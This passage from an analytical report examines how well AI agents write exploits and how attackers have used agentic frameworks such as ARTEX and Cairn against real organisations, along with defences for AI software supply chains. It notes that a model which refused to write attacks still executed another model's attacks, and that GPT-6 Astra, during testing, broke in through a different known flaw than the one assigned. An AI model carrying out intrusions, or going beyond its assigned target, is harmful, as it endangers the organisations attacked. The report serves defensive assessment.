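VIPER-MCP also triggered flaws in 120 of 130 servers already known to be vulnerable, compared with 47 and 35 for two existing scanners. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it triggered flaws in all of those again, it succeeded on 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Without the code-analysis step that matched a suspicious path to a particular tool, it triggered flaws in only 85 servers.

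Sun and colleagues also varied which model wrote the attacks and which model served as the agent under attack. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, the system triggered flaws in at most two servers because the model refused to help. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote them and Haiku was the agent under attack, the system triggered flaws in 83, so a model that refuses to write attacks may still carry out another model's.

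The agents often cleaned up suspicious inputs before calling a tool, and the attack needed five and eight rounds of revision in the two cases the researchers describe in detail. The tests ran on copies of the servers. As Padilla points out, VIPER-MCP did not test deployed servers, where a login or sandbox might have stopped the same attack.

### Results from newer models

OpenAI has reported much higher ExploitGym scores than those in the original study. In June 2026, it reported scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. In November, it reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

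These scores don't form a single trend, probably because the test conditions changed. GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high in OpenAI's test as in the original study, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber had five months earlier. The two November scores are safer to compare with each other, and they show an improvement of about 50% from one model to the next.

Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large jump between generations. It tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws, and some tasks require the model to find a new flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels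 are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can break into a whole simulated network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. By December, two models had completed an attack on a much harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, with no human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

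This result weakens the older objection that agents succeed only because researchers have left them a route to find. It provides less evidence about flaws in any particular AI library, because an attack on a network may also depend on stolen passwords and insecure settings.

### What a working exploit costs

The average cost of an attempt understates the cost of a working exploit because most attempts fail. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 on average, and 120 of 898 succeeded. The total cost was about $31,000, or $259 for each working exploit.

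| Model | Working exploits from 898 attempts | Average cost per attempt | Cost per working exploit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GLM-5.1 cost less than a fifth as much per attempt as GPT-5.5, but more than five times as much per exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 produced fewer exploits than Opus 4.6 but at a third of the cost each, because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped. The study gives no costs for Mythos Preview.

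The $259 figure depends heavily on what counts as success. If all 210 of GPT-5.5's flags count, the cost falls to $148. If only the 21 exploits that worked with standard defences count, it rises to almost $1,500, assuming those attempts would have cost the same. None of these figures includes a person's time or the computers the agent ran on.

Simpler flaws can cost far less to exploit. CVE-GENIE cost $2.77 per CVE, or about $5.40 per reproduced flaw if that average includes the failures. For many flaws in AI libraries, the cost is probably closer to CVE-GENIE's than to ExploitGym's. A model may take only a few minutes to write an exploit for a missing login check.

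Exploits cost more when the AI system must also find the flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that searched the Linux kernel, confirmed flaws, wrote exploits and generated patches. One run handled 948 flaws for $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 each. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives roughly $1,280. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would still need another way to get that initial access.

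The money also paid for work on flaws the system couldn't exploit. It reproduced 1,724 flaws in all, according to Bot Mutiny, and an earlier OpenAI model using the same system had exploited only 166.

Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, tested publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8 that was not in their training data. No model could find it in May. One found it for $43 in July, and by September the search cost $4.24 and took 13 minutes, according to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*. One flaw can't establish a general rate of decline, and the test measured only finding the flaw, not exploiting it.

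The way an agent connects to a model can affect the price. In *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of exploits against V8, sending requests directly to the provider instead of through a gateway halved the cost without changing the scores, because the provider could reuse text it had already processed.

### How a test differs from an attack

Agents in these tests know what they are attacking. In ExploitGym, they have the program's source code and can restore the target to a clean state after a failed attempt. Someone attacking a company often has to work out which version of a program the company runs and how the program is configured. A failed attempt may crash the server, and the company may then notice the attack or take the server offline.

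The agent also has less to do when the task description includes an input known to trigger a flaw, because it doesn't have to find the flaw or work out how to reach it. This advantage is smaller for AI libraries, because attackers can get much of the same help from a detailed advisory, such as the one for Langflow's public-workflow flaw.

A high score on an old flaw can also reflect memory rather than skill, because the model's training data may include a description of the flaw or even a published exploit for it. In one test, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to break in, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

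OpenAI responded by testing Astra on flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did substantially better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws, so memory can't explain all of the recent results. OpenAI's Linux run also produced at least ten exploitation techniques that nobody had documented before, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

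An attacker can still use an exploit that a model reproduces from its training data to break into servers that have gone unpatched for a year. Memorization is mainly a problem when researchers use a model's score on old flaws to predict how quickly it could attack a new one.

In most of these tests, no human defenders block the agent's address, isolate the server or replace stolen keys. An agent that makes hundreds of noisy attempts still passes if the last one works, whereas on a monitored network the first few might have exposed it. Tests on AISI's harder network show that stronger security controls don't necessarily stop the newest models, but not how every company's security staff would respond.

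An exploit that captures a flag once might still fail on a slightly different software version or crash the server half the time. *ExploitBench* partly checks for this by repeating some stages three times with different memory layouts. It still warns against treating its scores as a rate of real attacks, because an attacker has to turn the capability into a tool that works in practice.

Researchers also often turn off safety filters to measure the most a model can do. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in ExploitGym under the standard instructions, and the filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the agent used any tools. Attackers with ordinary accounts would face these filters, but the test doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get around them.

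### Why attackers may do better

Attackers can avoid a provider's filters by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On that estimate, people could roughly match the best laboratory results within about half a year, without any provider's permission.

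Attackers can also keep trying, whereas most of the main ExploitGym results come from one attempt per task with a two-hour limit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits near the end. Different models also succeeded on different flaws. Across all the runs, including the longer ones, the models exploited 239 of the 898 flaws in total, compared with 157 for the best model in the main test.

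Being able to choose among flaws helps an attacker even more. Suppose an attacker needs an exploit for any one of 20 flaws, and GPT-5.5 succeeds on 13.4% of such flaws, as it did in ExploitGym with standard defences off. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.866^20, or about 6%, so the attacker would have a 94% chance of getting at least one working exploit, for about $690. A company with dozens of AI packages therefore has to worry about all of their flaws, even if most attempts to exploit them would fail.

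An attacker can also spread the cost of one exploit over many victims. An exploit that costs $259 to write costs about 26 cents per server if used on 1,000 servers. It doesn't have to work every time, because a script can move on to the next address. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which agents running on a cheap open-weight model helped one operator compromise 395 organisations.

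Less experienced attackers may gain the most. Anthropic reports that people without security expertise can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. Attackers can also build on a model's partial work. An agent that fails after completing most of an exploit scores zero on a benchmark, but a skilled person might finish the exploit in an afternoon.

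## What threat intelligence shows about AI agents in real attacks

The best evidence that attackers use AI agents comes from servers they left exposed by mistake. During 2026, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike each found such servers, containing prompts, settings or session records. These servers show attackers using models against real victims, while laboratory tests can show only that a model is able to write an exploit. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because careful attackers don't leave such servers open.

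### The zero-day of May 2026

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, basing this judgment on the style of the script. The exploit targeted an administration tool's two-step login. Google alerted the tool's developers and thinks it may have stopped a planned mass attack before it began.

In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said that criminals' best option is to use a zero-day quickly and widely, because extortion makes it hard for them to keep using the same flaw for long.

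Besides the tutorial-like explanations and the invented severity score, the script had detailed help menus and a neat, textbook-style layout. These features are better evidence of who wrote the script than of who found the flaw.

Google's published argument that AI discovered the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login rules, and a model can work out from the code what the developer intended and notice that the exception contradicts it. A human reviewer can do that too, so the type of flaw is consistent with AI discovery but doesn't prove it.

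Google also has more direct evidence because it can see how people use its Gemini model, although it doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini for this exploit. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and check exploits for them. These prompts show what attackers were working on, but not whether they broke into anything.

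### An agent that turned patches into exploits

According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Google's September report found no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". It based this mainly on exploit_agent, a system that Google's analysts had found on an exposed server.

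*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw that was fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it. The system used several frontier models and some local models. In September, Google had only suggested that attackers might be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software. The discovery is direct evidence that at least one attacker had built a system to do so.

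The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, which let an intruder control a server through a web page, as well as data stolen from victims. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had planted. The stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

It is unclear how much of this exploit_agent did. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack without a human "at any stage of the intrusion", but the Google sentence it quotes covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A person could have stolen the data using the other scripts. A comment in the settings file called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing it. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google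 didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

N-days suit this kind of automation because a patch shows which lines changed, so the model has much less code to examine than if it were looking for a zero-day. Riley reports that Google considers n-days potentially the more efficient target for this reason.

Security researchers used language models to generate working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Attackers were already using the flaws as zero-days in late August. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise believes those attackers also used models to build their exploits, but a skilled person could write an exploit in four days, so the timing alone doesn't establish that models were used.

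Many AI-written exploits fail. Patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Failed exploits do no direct harm, but defenders may spend hours finding out that they don't work.

### ARTEX: banks, ministries and a software supplier

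Most of the agentic attack frameworks in these reports began as tools for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026, is the best known. It contains no model of its own. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that it directs whichever model the user connects, from first examining a target to copying its data.

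Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified servers associated with the campaign. Vehent writes that CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from those servers. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) refers to "multiple" institutions, so ARTEX may not have been used in all seven breaches.

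The attackers got in through a loan-status service and a mobile system for employees, both of which had weak access checks. If a service returns a customer's record to anyone who supplies the record's number, an attacker can collect records by changing the number. Vehent notes that security testers have been reporting this mistake for 20 years. An ordinary script could have exploited it, and the agents probably helped mainly by finding the weak services and working out how to query them.

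On 21 October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in a supply-chain compromise involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems. According to Vehent's summary, the agents entered customers' cloud accounts as an application the customers already trusted, so nobody had to sign in interactively. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. They used familiar methods, such as trying passwords across many accounts and abusing an application's permissions.

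On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported a larger espionage campaign. A Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). One server directed attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days and sometimes exposed the attackers' tools and the agents' transcripts.

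Far fewer than 200 of those targets are known to have been breached. The confirmed intrusions include the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike thinks a third foreign ministry was probably breached too. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press account cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

Markovic reports that the FBI warned in a 13 November alert that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since at least August against finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The first recorded misuse therefore came within about a month of ARTEX's release.

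### Cairn: a day of failure, then a zero-day

Cairn is more general. Its developer describes it as an engine for finding a path from a starting point to a goal, and it has no built-in structure for hacking. Zorz (2026) notes in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that it is unrelated to a defensive tool of the same name from Cisco Talos.

On 10 September, Amazon found a server that was accessible without a login and ran the AI tool Cairn. Its history covered about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia. According to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, the operator supplied internet addresses and asked the agents to "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine), and the agents then chose their own steps.

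The agents spent 16 hours on one server without success, taking 148 actions, an average of one every six and a half minutes. A person could work at that pace but would have needed sleep, and one action may have involved many commands. The agents also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and other sources, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked.

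The agents finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program that helps researchers label medical scans and train AI models on them. Its upload function had a path traversal flaw. *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the program requires no login by default. The agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server.

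The agents gained full control of the machine only in a later session. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects a headline that said this took 11 minutes. A person stepped in once, to connect the agents to a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had broken into that network through the same flaw.

Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or public mention, though somebody could have known of the flaw and kept quiet. The evidence that AI found this flaw is much stronger than in Google's May case, because Amazon could follow the agents' work up to the break-in instead of inferring it from a finished script.

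Google had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure by the end of September, but the attack on MONAI Label had already happened. Amazon didn't publish it until 20 November. It is debatable whether a program for labelling scans counts as "infrastructure", but MONAI Label is clearly open-source AI software, and the flaw was of a familiar type.

Greig reports that the maintainers fixed the flaw after Amazon contacted them. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed, so the fix may have been added to the source code before it was included in a version users could install. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA has since added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. A laboratory still running an affected version should keep it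 off the open internet, even if it has installed every available update.

Other attackers have used Cairn. Greig cites the security company Gambit, which documented a criminal group using it to break into online retailers. Google saw Cairn in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector.

### Most victims ran ordinary software

These cases leave little doubt that attackers now use AI. They are weak evidence that AI agents are attacking AI libraries, however, because most reported targets were loan services, cloud accounts, ministries, shops and ordinary websites. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

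Attacks on AI software don't necessarily use AI. TeamPCP stole keys through LiteLLM and other packages, and the published accounts don't describe it using a model to do so. There are only a few cases in which attackers used, or may have used, AI against AI software or something close to it.

| Case | What AI did | AI-related target | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, September 2026 | Found and exploited a zero-day | MONAI Label | Somebody may have known of the flaw privately |
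| Cairn, same campaign | Used a flaw to map an internal network | Qdrant, a vector database | The map did not lead to a break-in |
| Attacks on Sysdig's decoys, 2026 | Directed attacks on a known flaw | Marimo, a notebook for data scientists | The targets were decoys |
| ARTEX, reported by Amazon in November 2026 | Took part in credential theft | AI models | No flaw in an AI library is described |
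| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Probably wrote parts of the malware | Ray | Ordinary scanning found the victims |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | May have directed the attack | Build pipelines and an AI code reviewer | A person may have chosen the steps |

Only the first two cases have a published record of agents choosing their own steps in an attack on AI software at a real organisation. Otto also mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That agent didn't appear to be choosing specific targets, so the incident is weak evidence of which software attackers choose.

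The list is likely to grow. The operator's instructions contained only addresses and a goal and didn't mention Qdrant or MONAI Label. The agents tried whatever software they found on the universities' machines. An agent that works this way will attack AI software more often as more organisations install it, even if nobody tells the agent to look for it.

### How many attackers have these tools?

Some attackers carelessly leave their tools exposed, so outsiders can count them. In late November, the security organisation Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools worldwide (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*).

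The scan is best read as a sign that the tools have spread widely within months of release. It can't be used to count attackers, because companies use the same tools to test their own systems and one person can run several copies. It also misses any copy whose owner has restricted access to it, as a competent spy would.

Switzerland's cyber agency observed that the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had "almost doubled" since October, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). That figure is hard to combine with Shadowserver's because an exposed AI agent isn't necessarily a hacking tool.

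The same article reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, one of these frameworks, in September and discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project, and some independent copies remain available. Kaspersky had already described attackers using the framework in educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, where it helped them move from a first foothold to control of the whole network.

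### How investigators recognise AI, and how they can be wrong

Session records from an attacker's server are the strongest evidence, because they show what the operator asked for and what the agent did next. But they also include the agent's own claims of success, which may be false, so investigators need to check those claims against the victim's logs or stolen data.

These records may also overrepresent noisy, inexperienced attackers, making agents look less effective than they are when skilled attackers use them. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) describes an attacker who connected the DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and let it find targets, choose exploits and launch attacks. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 saw the operation only because the attacker made a careless mistake.

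Companies that host models can search their users' prompts, which is how Google learned of the work on routers. But each provider sees only its own service, and an attacker can split a job among several providers' models so that no provider sees all of it.

The style of a script is weaker evidence, and it is getting weaker as more programmers use AI for ordinary work. If most new scripts contain a model's explanations and tidy help menus, finding them in an exploit shows only that its author wrote the script in the usual way, and the author may have found the flaw without AI. An attacker can also delete the comments, so their absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the script.

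Speed is the sign of an AI agent that is easiest to misread. The operator who moved from a Marimo notebook to a second server in eight seconds was a person running prepared scripts. Long, unbroken activity is slightly better evidence, but an ordinary password-guessing program also runs all night. The evidence is more convincing when the attacker repeatedly changes plan in response to unexpected results, at a pace no person could sustain.

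Victims often see even less. In the South Korean breaches, requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and each looked like a normal query. Vehent argues that defenders could recognise the attack only by combining weak signals, such as one session touching an unusual number of customers' records. Those signals reveal bulk theft, but they don't show whether an AI agent was involved, because a script would produce them too. Only files from the attackers' servers connected the breaches to ARTEX.

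Investigators can also correctly identify the use of AI in an attack but misidentify the attacker. Amazon had only moderate confidence that its Cairn operator was linked to China, based on evidence such as the language of the prompts and the time zone (Prokerala, *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*, 2026). CrowdStrike found personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong as the possible attacker in the South Korean bank breaches, but it couldn't confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026).

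The evidence that exploit_agent had a Russian-speaking operator is a set of comments in Russian. One is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user. If so, the comment still suggests that the user was chatting in Russian, but it is weak evidence of who built the system or for whom.

All of these companies sell security products, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI. But their separate reports support one another on the main point, since several of the companies found the same frameworks in unrelated attacks.

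### Can providers still cut attackers off?

Vehent's pessimistic conclusion from ARTEX is that when an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider sees the prompts and there is no account to close. When an attacker instead rents a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can notice the abuse and close the account. Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, and Anthropic later shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that had run 80% to 90% autonomously.

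According to Vehent, the South Korean attackers relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. They didn't need the strongest models because the weaknesses were simple. In BB Arena's laboratory test on web applications, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within one solution of the leading model, which supports this point.

Many attackers still choose to use models hosted by AI companies, which can close their accounts. The suspect in the South Korean case also used Anthropic's Claude Code, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). Claude Code normally sends its requests to models that Anthropic hosts. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the espionage group combined DeepSeek with "another commercial LLM".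 The operator of exploit_agent had keys for several frontier models. Even open-weight models often run on their developers' servers, because that is cheaper and easier than buying the hardware, and the developers can then close attackers' accounts too.

Attackers also go to considerable trouble to get access to the best hosted models. In May, Google described services that register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and switch accounts to avoid limits. Closing one account may therefore not delay an attacker for long.

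Running a large model privately requires expensive processors, which gives cloud companies another chance to intervene. Attackers can avoid paying for them by breaking into someone else's cloud account. Matthews reports that some victims of this kind of theft faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Vehent cites a China-linked group that Google saw running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. A cloud company or its customer may notice a sudden rise in processor use, even though neither can see suspicious prompts as a model provider could.

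How much an AI provider can delay attackers by refusing them access to its models depends on the attack. If only the newest models can carry it out, the delay could be four to seven months, which is how far AISI estimates open-weight models lag behind. Defenders could use that time to find and fix some of the flaws attackers would exploit. Refusing access would not delay an attack on a loan service that hands out other people's records, because models good enough to exploit it are already free to download.

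## What tests of defences show

Closing an attacker's account with an AI provider doesn't protect a server that already accepts connections from anyone, so most of the defence is up to the people who write, publish and run the software. Each measure interrupts an attack at a particular step, from the first connection to the use of a stolen key. For many measures, the best evidence is an argument about whether they would have stopped a past incident. Such an argument is weaker evidence than a test, because an attacker who was blocked might have tried something else.

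### Keeping strangers off a server

A login that is on by default protects owners who never change a setting. Ray is adopting one. Counting open clusters before and after the change would show how much it helps, but existing counts are a poor baseline because they range from 315 to more than 230,000.

Langflow's flaws give a rough idea of how much a login protects. Expel writes that turning off the automatic login and requiring credentials closes three of the six flaws it examined. Attackers could exploit two of the others despite a login, and Expel somewhat overstates the protection against the public-workflow flaw, because visitors to a public chatbot have no accounts. A login still keeps out many attackers, since none of the four flaws in Sysdig's honeypot reports required an account.

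Zhou and colleagues found login flaws in all 119 OAuth-protected MCP servers they tested. The July 2026 revision of MCP fixes one login weakness. An MCP client often deals with several login servers, and in a "mix-up" attack a malicious one tricks the client into sending it a login code that a legitimate server issued. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says that clients must now check which server issued each response and that this closes the whole class of mix-up attacks. Users benefit only once their applications support the revision. Anthropic was rolling it out across its own products in July, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The check does not protect servers that have no login, which the standard still allows.

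Network isolation keeps outsiders from sending requests to the server. Czarniak recommends putting internal systems behind a proxy that checks the user's identity and device, and dividing the internal network into small zones so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. This is guidance, not a test result. Isolation should defeat ordinary scanners, which can attack only what they can reach, but it doesn't stop every attack. Attackers could exploit Ray's DNS rebinding flaw through a developer's browser, and two OpenAI models completed an attack on AISI's better-defended test network.

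### Loading files without running code

Expel recommends replacing pickle with safetensors for any model from an untrusted source. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. People who still need a pickle file often check it first with a scanner, which typically uses a denylist of functions that a harmless model shouldn't call.

*PickleBall* (2025) tested two scanners on malicious files built for the study. ModelScan inspects a file without running it, while ModelTracer monitors what the file does as it loads. Both missed a file that wrote data to a location of the attacker's choice. The function it used wasn't on ModelScan's list of unsafe functions, and ModelTracer didn't count writing files as malicious. ModelScan also missed a second file, which reached a dangerous function through a module that the scanner treated as safe. ModelTracer detected that file, but only after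 the harmful call had run.

The test shows that a clean scan is a poor reason to load a stranger's pickle file on a machine that holds keys. It doesn't measure how often real malicious models get through, because the researchers designed these files to get past the scanners. A list of permitted functions would be harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones, but it would reject some unusual, harmless models.

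Software such as Langflow runs users' code by design, so a safer file format can't solve its main problem. Expel recommends confining that code at the operating-system level, with containers, gVisor or Firecracker, instead of relying on a library's own list of permitted operations. Expel reports no test of this advice.

Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, whereas gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the workload and the host's, and Firecracker gives each workload its own small virtual machine. OpenAI's system wrote exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws that let someone with limited access take over a machine. Some of those exploits may need functions that a container blocks, but a container is still a weaker barrier than it was when such exploits were rare and expensive.

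A sandbox is also of little use if the attacker's target is inside it. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues for separating permission to use the network from permission to read secrets, so that malware can't both read a key and send it out. LiteLLM's pipeline lacked this separation in March, when it ran the Trivy scanner in an environment that held publishing keys Trivy didn't need.

### Making stolen publishing keys less useful

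With trusted publishing, the build pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential. PyPI recommends this over stored tokens, which a thief can use long after stealing them. In March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM directly to PyPI with a stolen credential. If that was a stored publishing token, as PyPI's account indicates, trusted publishing would probably have blocked this route.

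According to PyPI, attestations (signed records of how a release was published) let users notice a release that bypassed the normal workflow. If LiteLLM had published attestations before March, the malicious uploads that month would have lacked them. By October, LiteLLM had short-lived credentials and signed images, so the attacker took over the pipeline itself, and a check of this kind would have found nothing wrong because the pipeline signed the malware.

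Robert objects that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, which concentrates risk in a few companies and leaves everyone who uses other platforms dependent on tokens. npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026, so the list of supported platforms is growing, but slowly.

Since May, npm has also offered staged publishing, in which the pipeline queues a release and a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that maintainers allow their pipelines only to stage releases. A worm that steals such a pipeline's credentials could then add packages to the queue but not release them. This protection works only if maintainers turn the feature on and check each release before approving it.

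GitHub describes several other changes from 2026 in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after their email address changes, which gives the real owner time to react. The standard action for copying source code no longer fetches an outsider's code in commonly exploited workflows unless the maintainer allows it. Fetching outside code in such a workflow is the kind of mistake attackers exploited at Trivy.

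GitHub also added the safer setting to older versions of the action, but a project that pins the action to a commit ID, as security guides advise, has to update the ID to get the setting. GitHub's overview gives no figures for how many attacks these changes have stopped.

PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a post by Seth Larson that Willison quotes. Before this change, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old release that people trusted, though nobody was known to have done so.

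### Scanning packages before release

In July, npm announced that it would scan every new package before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) puts the usual delay at about five minutes. The scan can release the package, hold it for human review, or block it.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but points out that npm was already scanning every package version when Shai-Hulud spread. npm has published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. In April, GitHub wrote that a person reviewed each detection, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware doubts that people can review detections within five minutes and concludes that blocking is now automatic.

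An experienced analyst predicts that the scanner will catch crude malware but miss packages that start clean and turn malicious in a later update, or that wait for a trigger. This is a prediction, not a measurement. Running the same scanner before a package is released should still do more good than running it afterwards, because malware caught before release has no victims.

### Pinning versions and waiting

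A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, along with a checksum of each file, so the installer rejects any file that differs. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers alone is not enough because it lacks the checksums. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected by the March attack because it pinned its dependencies. But *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious version.

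Projects still have to update eventually. Several tools now offer a cooldown, which makes projects wait until a release has been public for a set time.

| Tool | Delay before a new release | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot (GitHub's update service) | Three days by default since July 2026 | GitHub |
| pnpm (JavaScript installer) | 24 hours by default since April 2026 | Robert |
| npm | Available since February 2026, off by default | Robert |
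| Renovate (update service) | Three days for npm packages in its "best practices" settings | *Package managers need to cool down* |
| uv (Python installer) | The user sets the length | PyPI |

*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that one update service, Depfu, introduced such a delay in 2019 to reduce the number of updates developers had to handle. Protection against malware became a motive later.

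The case for waiting before installing new releases rests on how quickly people have caught past attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that a 12-hour wait would have been enough to avoid two major npm attacks, which lasted about three and four hours. The malicious Trivy, LiteLLM and telnyx releases were also available for less than 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them all.

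The sample consists mostly of attacks that people caught quickly, and it can't include backdoors that nobody has found yet. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against code that lies dormant. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the cooldown ends.

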